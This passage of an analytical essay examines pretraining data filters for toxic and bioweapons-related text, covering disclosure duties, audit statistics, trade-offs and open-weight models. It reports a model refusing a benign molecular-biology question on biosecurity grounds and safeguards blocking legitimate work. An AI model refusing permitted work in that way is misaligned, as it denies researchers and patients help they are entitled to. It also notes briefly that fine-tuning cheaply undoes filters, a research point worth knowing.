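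*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text for OpenAI's model, released in September 2026, as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. A safety filter that removed just 0.1 percent of 10 trillion tokens would remove 10 billion, or about 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits some of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data.

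The training data section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic doesn't explain there what it classified documents for, or whether it used the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues had tested a year earlier.

Google is a little more specific about offensive text. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material among the material the company filtered out. The later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card for the training data.

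The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes an open-weight model that Reflection released in November 2026, shows that a developer can publish detailed figures about its filtering. One set of quality rules removed 68.3 percent of the tokens in the English web text, and a quality classifier then removed 55 percent of what was left. Reflection also measured a kind of wrong removal. A widely used set of quality rules would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages that Reflection had chosen to keep, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. The report gives no figures for the filter against sexual content and doesn't mention a weapons filter, though Reflection plans to filter for individual harms in future.

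### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the form's section on data processing covers two subjects: how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and how it removed illegal content.

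Most of the text lost this way is legal, such as a page on contraception, a tweet in African American English or a paper on influenza, so a developer can complete the EU AI Office's form without mentioning that a filter removed it. In the section on illegal content, OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules and classifiers. It entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* that the form sets only a minimum, so developers can add more.

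The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular content went into a model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none, including gpt-oss. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

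Outsiders wouldn't learn much about safety filters from a better grade, because only 17 of the 242 checks in the grading scheme concern data processing. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code is voluntary. Blankvoort and colleagues expect developers to meet most of the Act's requirements through confidential documents, so the AI Office may learn more about filters than the public does.

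### How to audit a filter

The developer has to plan to keep the removed documents before the filter runs, because outsiders can't examine them once they are deleted. Storing them takes little space. The 42 billion tokens that the word list removed from C4 would take up about 170 gigabytes at four characters per token, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer should also store each document's score and the documents that the filter kept.

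The auditor then draws documents at random from the whole removed set. Choosing the highest-scoring documents, or an equal number from each source, would give a misleading average. If a share *p* of *n* sampled documents turns out to be harmless, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 60 percent of a sample of 400 removed documents are harmless, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 4.8 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 55 and 65 percent. The size of the removed set hardly matters, so a sample of 400 works about as well for 30 million removals as for 30,000. The real margin would be wider if many of the documents were near-identical pages from one website.

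| Documents read | Margin if 60% are harmless | Expected documents from a group found in 0.1% of removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points | 0.1 |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 0.4 |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 10 |

Several people should judge each document against a written definition of the target, without seeing the filter's score. Mixing in some documents that the filter kept helps, because readers who know that the filter flagged every document may look harder for a reason. Some readers should come from the groups that the filter affects, such as speakers of African American English for a toxicity filter, or virologists and doctors for a weapons filter. Three readers who spend five minutes on each of 400 documents need 100 hours in total.

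The readers should sort the removed text into wrong removals, dual-use text, and text that the developer clearly meant to remove. Since readers in past audits often disagreed, the auditor should publish each reader's totals as well as the majority's.

A language model can label many more documents if people first measure its errors. Suppose it labels 65 percent of the removed documents harmless. On documents that people have also read, it gives that label to 90 percent of the harmless ones and 20 percent of the hazardous ones. The true harmless share *h* then satisfies

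0.9*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = 0.65,

which gives about 64 percent. Measuring those error rates takes a fair number of human labels. Arnett and colleagues had people label only 15 passages to check their language model's labels. Even if a model agreed with the readers on all 15, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 82 percent.

A random sample of the removed documents would let outsiders estimate the filter's precision at the corpus's own base rate and the number of wrong removals. If the filter removed 4 million documents and 60 percent of the sample is harmless, about 2.4 million removals were wrong, give or take 200,000.

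The auditor can also use the stored scores to test a higher threshold without reading more documents. Suppose 240 of the 400 documents are harmless and 160 are hazardous, and a higher threshold would have kept 150 of the harmless ones and 10 of the hazardous ones. By raising the threshold, the developer could avoid 62 percent of its wrong removals but would miss 6 percent of the hazardous documents it now catches.

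Estimating recall takes more work. If 0.1 percent of the kept documents are hazardous, a random sample of 400 will probably contain none. The auditor can read extra documents from just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common, and give each one less weight in the estimate.

If a developer can afford to train two models, one with the filter and one without, comparing them shows whether the removals changed what a model can do. Reflection already tests changes to its training data on a series of smaller models, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and treats any change in compute efficiency below 5 percent as noise. A developer with such a system could test its safety filter the same way, but it would need tests with many questions on the subjects the filter might wrongly remove. When two models each answer about half the questions correctly, measuring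 the difference to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 2,100 questions, if their answers are independent. The benign-biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used had about 450 questions.

### Groups that a random sample misses

A sample of 400 is far too small for studying rare groups. If a group appears in 0.1 percent of the removed documents, there is a 67 percent chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) that the sample contains no document about it. Finding 400 such documents by random sampling would require reading about 400,000 removed documents.

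The auditor should instead search the whole unfiltered corpus for documents that mention the group, and sample the removed and kept ones separately. Suppose a search for "lesbian" finds 40,000 removed pages and 160,000 kept ones. The filter has removed 20 percent of the pages that mention lesbians, but some of those were pornography. Readers check 400 pages from each set and judge 30 percent of the removed pages and 95 percent of the kept pages harmless. The estimates are then

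- harmless pages removed: 0.30 × 40,000 = 12,000
- harmless pages kept: 0.95 × 160,000 = 152,000
- share of harmless pages removed: 12,000 / 164,000 ≈ 7.3 percent.

With samples of this size, the true figure is probably between 6 and 8 percent. If the same calculation for pages about straight couples gave 2 percent, the filter would be removing harmless pages about lesbians at more than three times that rate.

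Comparing removal rates between groups requires a count of all of each group's documents, including those the filter kept. The rates also depend on how those documents are found. A word list misses pages that use other terms, and if a dialect model is used instead, readers have to confirm its labels before they judge anything else.

### Reasons for secrecy, and ways round them

Developers of weapons filters have a good reason not to publish their full blocklists or the text they remove. A full blocklist would show which terms experts consider most revealing. The removed text would be a collection of hazardous material, already sorted, that an attacker could use to train the missing knowledge back into an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues compromised by publishing only a small random sample of their terms.

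This reason is much weaker for filters against offensive text. The word list used for C4 was already public, and people who want to find abuse online don't need a list of removed pages.

Competition and the risk of copyright claims also make companies secretive about pretraining, according to Stella Biderman of EleutherAI in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A list of removed pages would show what a company had copied, even if it never trained on those pages. Open Future (2024), a European policy organisation, accepts that developers can't publish all their training data, but argues that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse for withholding information about it.

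A developer could publish much of what makes an audit useful without disclosing hazardous text. The published totals could include the share of documents removed, the share that readers placed in each of the three categories (with margins of error), and removal rates for broad subjects such as virology or public health. Chen and colleagues, for example, could have stated in one more sentence how many flagged documents they read and how they chose them.

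Outsiders may not trust figures that a company produces about itself. A trusted auditor could read the removed documents on the company's premises and publish only the results. The auditor should draw the sample, because the company could otherwise leave out embarrassing documents. Before the auditor picks random entries from the list of removals, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. The auditor could then check that the company hasn't altered the list.

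Outsiders could also supply documents for the developer to test. A group of hospitals might send a developer 10,000 harmless patient leaflets and ask how many its weapons filter would remove. If the filter would remove 200, its false-positive rate on those leaflets is 2 percent, and the developer hasn't had to reveal the blocklist or the removed set. An attacker could use the same service to learn which passages trigger the filter, so the developer should answer only for large batches from organisations it knows.

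## How should the losses be weighed against the reduction in hazard?

A filter is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes, compared with what would have happened without it. The harm it prevents therefore doesn't include hazards that another safeguard would have stopped anyway, and a loss matters less if someone can easily reverse it later.

A toxicity filter makes a model less likely to insult its users or write abuse for them to post. Each case does limited harm, and cases can be common enough for a developer to measure their rate. There are also good alternatives, since Welbl and colleagues reduced toxic output more by screening what a model wrote than by filtering its training data. Users of an open-weight model can switch off such a screen, but they may also be able to undo the filter's effect by fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues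 had trained on filtered text, the models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones. So the benefit is modest, and much of the loss falls on the groups that the filter should protect.

Weapons filters reduce a hazard that is rare and possibly enormous. How much they reduce it depends on the other obstacles an attacker faces. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures proposed by RAND, a research organisation, including disrupting access to materials and detecting misuse early. Suppose a model would cause 1,000 deaths a year in expectation (the sum of each outcome's death toll multiplied by its probability) and a filter would prevent a fifth of them, or 200. If checks on orders for synthetic DNA would stop nine in ten of the attacks anyway, the filter prevents only 20 deaths but still removes the same amount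 of medical text.

A developer can restore some of the lost knowledge through a search tool or further training, but only if they know what the filter removed, such as an article on a rare immune disorder.

### When to stop lowering the threshold

A filter can be worthwhile as a whole and still be too strict. The developer should lower the threshold only while the next documents removed cut enough hazard to justify the legitimate text lost with them. If Δ*H* is the fall in hazard from the next batch of removals, Δ*L* is the loss of legitimate ability, and *v* is the number of units of ability that one unit of hazard is worth, the rule is to continue while

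*v* × Δ*H* > Δ*L*.

The models from *Deep Ignorance* show why the next batch matters more than the total. The table breaks the strictest filter into three steps and gives the change in two scores at each step, in percentage points. The proxy score is the average of the two WMDP-Bio tests, and a fall in it is good. The general score is the average of the four general tests.

| Step | Proxy score | General score |
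|---|---|---|
| No filter to two-stage filter, threshold 0.5 | −6.0 | −0.3 |
| Threshold 0.5 to 0.0105 | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| Two-stage filter to blocklist alone | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| All three steps | −9.8 | −0.5 |

Together, the steps look worthwhile because they reduce hazardous knowledge by almost 10 points and general ability by only half a point. The last step, from two stages to one throughout training, looks much worse. It lowers the proxy score by 0.6 points and the general score by 1.8, so it is worth taking only if a point of hazardous knowledge matters more than three points of general ability.

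The rule works this way if one takes the scores at face value, but the differences in the last step are too small to trust. The fall of 0.6 points comes entirely from the test with hidden options and could easily be chance. More than half of the fall in the general score comes from the erratic LAMBADA test. The rise of 1.6 points in the middle step is probably noise too, since there is no obvious reason removing more biology should help.

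The last step certainly removes more text, including nearly 4 million extra documents from the final-stage data. Without good evidence that this makes the model safer, a developer should stop at two stages. O'Brien and colleagues conclude only that every combination of filters had its strengths, and that the choice depends on how a developer balances reducing hazard against keeping general knowledge.

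### What is a point of hazardous knowledge worth?

A developer might still take the last step if the catastrophe is bad enough, because even a slight chance of preventing it could outweigh a real loss. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. At 1 to 10 million dollars per life, that is 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year.

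Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people according to the essay. The essay's estimate is that such models would raise the chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year. 100,000 deaths would require an increase of about 0.33 points, but the estimate is so rough that a factor of three hardly matters.

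The larger disagreement is about how many people would attempt an attack. One reader objected that even without biological weapons, terrorists could already do far more damage than they do. The essay's author agreed that this lowers the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would justify the estimate, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others.

Suppose a stricter filter cuts the risk from terrorists by 0.1 percent, but the worse medical answers it produces cause 10 deaths a year. If the risk is 100,000 deaths a year, the filter prevents 100 deaths and is worthwhile. If the risk is 1,000 deaths a year, it prevents one death and causes ten. The filter breaks even at 10,000. People who agree on everything about the filter can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how large the risk from terrorists is.

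The 0.1 percent in this example is as uncertain as the death toll, and a proxy score does little to narrow it. The questions in WMDP-Bio cover fairly harmless facts. An attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a workable plan, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a direct test of risk might have to cover images and the use of tools. There is also no reason to think that every point on the test reflects the same change in risk. A fall from 40 to 30 percent might make no difference to an attacker who couldn't have used the model anyway, or it might mean the model has lost the one fact another attacker was missing. The *Deep Ignorance* models were probably too weak to help anyone make a weapon even without a filter, so their scores are useful mainly as a guide to what filtering might do in stronger models.

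A very high estimate of the danger also can't justify every removal. Someone who is very worried about pandemics has good reason to filter a lot of virology, including papers that have only a small chance of helping an attacker. But removing an article about a cancelled basketball tournament doesn't reduce the risk at all, however many people an attack could kill, so they have as much reason as anyone else to want the filter to keep it.

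### Is too little filtering the commoner mistake?

EleutherAI, the research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* project, thinks the reduction in hazard is worth the losses because its blocklist did little damage on most benchmarks. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one even after a user has removed every refusal.

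This is a good argument for having a filter. It is a weaker argument for a strict one, because the benchmarks could have missed narrow losses, and because even small losses have to be weighed against the reduction in hazardous knowledge, most of which came from the first few million documents removed.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic treat the threshold as a setting that a developer can choose to suit a model's use, and they don't recommend a general level of strictness. A company that makes a homework helper could accept a greater loss of virology knowledge than one that makes a research assistant for vaccine developers. To help with the choice, the researchers trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and plotted knowledge of weapons-related subjects against other abilities. Applying the marginal rule requires this information, and more developers should produce it.

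However, the developer can adjust the threshold only before training. Anyone who later finds it was too strict has to retrain the model, or at least train it further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) regards changes to pretraining data as a powerful way to limit dual-use knowledge, but warns that experiments with them are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Developers therefore have a reason to read the removed documents before training starts.

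### The objections to blocklists

Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to use blocklists on web text at all. They argue that a word list removes harmless text, such as a page on same-sex marriage legislation, and keeps hateful text that contains no listed word, such as an innuendo or a polite insult. They call the result an allocational harm, meaning that a system gives some groups less of a benefit than others. For example, gay or Black people may get worse translations and search results if a model learns little from text by and about them.

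For offensive text, this advice is sound, because a developer who has a classifier gains little from letting a word list remove pages by itself. The argument doesn't rule out using a list to pick pages for a second check. It also applies less to weapons filters, where the listed words are technical terms and a list followed by a classifier has worked well. But a weapons blocklist that removes pages without a second check has much the same fault as C4's blocklist.

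Stranisci and colleagues make the broader charge that filters and guardrails cause "epistemic erasure." The phrase draws on epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. One kind occurs when listeners believe someone less because of who they are. Another occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its experience, often because the group had little part in shaping the society's concepts. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for instance, women who suffered it found it hard to explain what was wrong.

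A filter could discard a transgender woman's account of her medical treatment because of the words she uses for her body, as if what she knows were worthless. If it discards thousands of such accounts, the model may not learn the terms in which transgender people describe their lives, and may answer their questions in other people's terms.

The charge is more serious than a complaint about error rates, but it needs more evidence. Stranisci and colleagues counted sentences that mention a group, without establishing who wrote them, and they didn't train models to measure what was lost. Some of the sentences may have been hostile, and removing those could make a model more likely to take transgender people seriously.

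Their way of judging individual sentences is still useful. They asked each annotator what harm could come from keeping a sentence and what harm could come from removing it. For example, the annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed a political view, and to remove 41 because they treated sex workers as goods and 35 because they encouraged risky behaviour such as drug use. Most toxicity labels record only whether a text is offensive, so a classifier trained on them has no information about the harm that removing text could do.

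### Does ignorance of a danger leave people less safe?

Another argument against filtering is that it can remove information a model needs to warn people about a hazard. A nurse might describe a patient with a black, painless sore and ask what it could be. A model trained on material about anthrax can mention the disease and suggest calling the public health authorities, but one trained without that material may suggest a spider bite. People who design vaccines or plan for outbreaks need the information even more.

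There is some evidence that filtering can remove useful knowledge along with the hazard. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising abuse. In Rathi and Radford's test of a medical filter, one filtered model confidently gave the wrong cause of botulism. A filtered model may also be worse at noticing that a request is dangerous. This matters if it has a search tool, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous text they were given.

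O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between tendencies and precise facts partly answers this question. A model must be able to recognise insults to decline to write them, but it doesn't need to know a production protocol to avoid supplying one.

Warning people about a hazard also requires different knowledge from using it in an attack. Recognising anthrax requires knowledge of its symptoms, how people catch it and whom to call, but not of how to grow and dry the bacteria. A narrowly targeted filter could leave the knowledge needed for warnings in the training data, though one trained on a broad set of virology papers probably won't. Some defensive work, such as predicting which mutations would defeat a vaccine, does require the hazardous details. For that, the developer could give vetted researchers a separate model or a database, and could use an unfiltered model to monitor requests to the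 filtered one.

### Who gains and who loses

The total of gains and losses doesn't show how they are distributed. A weapons filter makes everyone very slightly safer, but the losses fall mainly on patients with certain diseases and on the doctors and virologists who treat or study those diseases. An average over all users can hide these losses, just as a general test score can hide a model's lost knowledge of one subject.

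These people also benefit from the filter, since a virologist can die in a pandemic like anyone else. Societies often accept uneven burdens for public safety, as when biosafety rules slow down laboratories but not offices. But such rules usually come from public bodies, and the laboratories know the rules and can object to them. Someone who gets a poor answer about hepatitis from a chatbot doesn't know whether a filter caused it and had no say in the filter's threshold.

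Toxicity filters are unfair in a different way, because the same groups stand to gain and to lose. Gay people benefit if a model is less likely to produce text that insults them, but are worse off if it contains less information about their lives. Developers can ask them how they would weigh the two, though they won't all agree. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to ask affected groups how training data represents them, and to publish word lists with figures on how often the lists flag text about each group.

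For biology, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that individual developers shouldn't decide alone which data to leave out. It proposes a deliberative process to identify the types of data that most enable misuse, with restrictions narrow enough to leave the vast majority of biological data easily accessible. The LessWrong essay similarly suggests that an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, could legitimately decide whether to release a dangerous open-weight model. Either process would be slow, and a company racing to release its next model might ignore it, but it would at least include virologists and patients. A developer who can't wait could still make up for some of the damage, for instance by adding reliable medical text on the subjects the filter affected most.

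### Open-weight models and models that a company serves

A company that runs a model on its own servers has other ways to prevent misuse, such as screening questions and answers, banning accounts and watching for suspicious patterns. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic blocked, of scientists using Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The company can also correct mistakes in these safeguards quickly, whereas an overly strict pretraining filter would be harder to fix. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology.

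These safeguards have failures of their own. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The safeguards also block legitimate work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a common laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples so that doctors can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave answers that an expert in the method graded at 85 percent.

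A pretraining filter can be a useful extra safeguard for a served model because it doesn't switch off by accident and still works if a user jailbreaks the model. But it prevents only the misuse that the other safeguards miss, so the case for accepting large losses of legitimate text is weak. A narrow filter combined with access for vetted users makes more sense.

Open-weight models lose most of the other layers of protection. Users can remove refusals and screening, and nobody can monitor what they do. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* points out that nobody can recall a model after its release. Filtering has few substitutes here, which justifies a stricter threshold than for a served model of the same ability. The LessWrong essay judges that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths,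 but it still says that companies should at least filter virology out of the training data.

How much stricter depends on how long the protection lasts. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with the right training data and the skill to use it could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than 100 dollars of computing time. It cost between 47 and 79 dollars to restore what their own largest protein model had lost. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data is the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and someone collecting truly hazardous text would need rarer expertise.

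That reply works better for text than for biological sequences. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that outsiders can fine-tune a biological model on virus data that its developers left out, if the data is still online. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) accordingly calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". *The Open-Weight Problem* argues that making misuse harder is still worthwhile when it would otherwise be trivial. This is true for attackers who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model, who may well be the majority.

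A filter that is cheap to undo provides less protection, but it also hinders skilled researchers less. A virology laboratory with public sequence data and a competent programmer can restore a filtered protein model for the price of a textbook. People who can't retrain a model, such as patients and doctors in small clinics, still lose what the filter removed.

The benefit of filtering an open-weight model also depends on whether attackers have an equally capable model without a filter. If they do, they will use that instead. Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI was already serving and rated below its "high" level of biological risk. A filter matters most on the most capable open-weight model available, and it matters more if other developers also filter their models.

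The comparison also depends on whether the developer would have released the model without the filter. The AI Security Institute says developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing a model's weights. The filter reduces the hazard if the company would have published the weights anyway, but if the company publishes them only because of the filter, the hazard may go up even though the filter works as intended. In that case, the benefits of the open release to researchers and patients should also be counted, but the company can't treat the whole fall in the proxy score as a reduction in risk.
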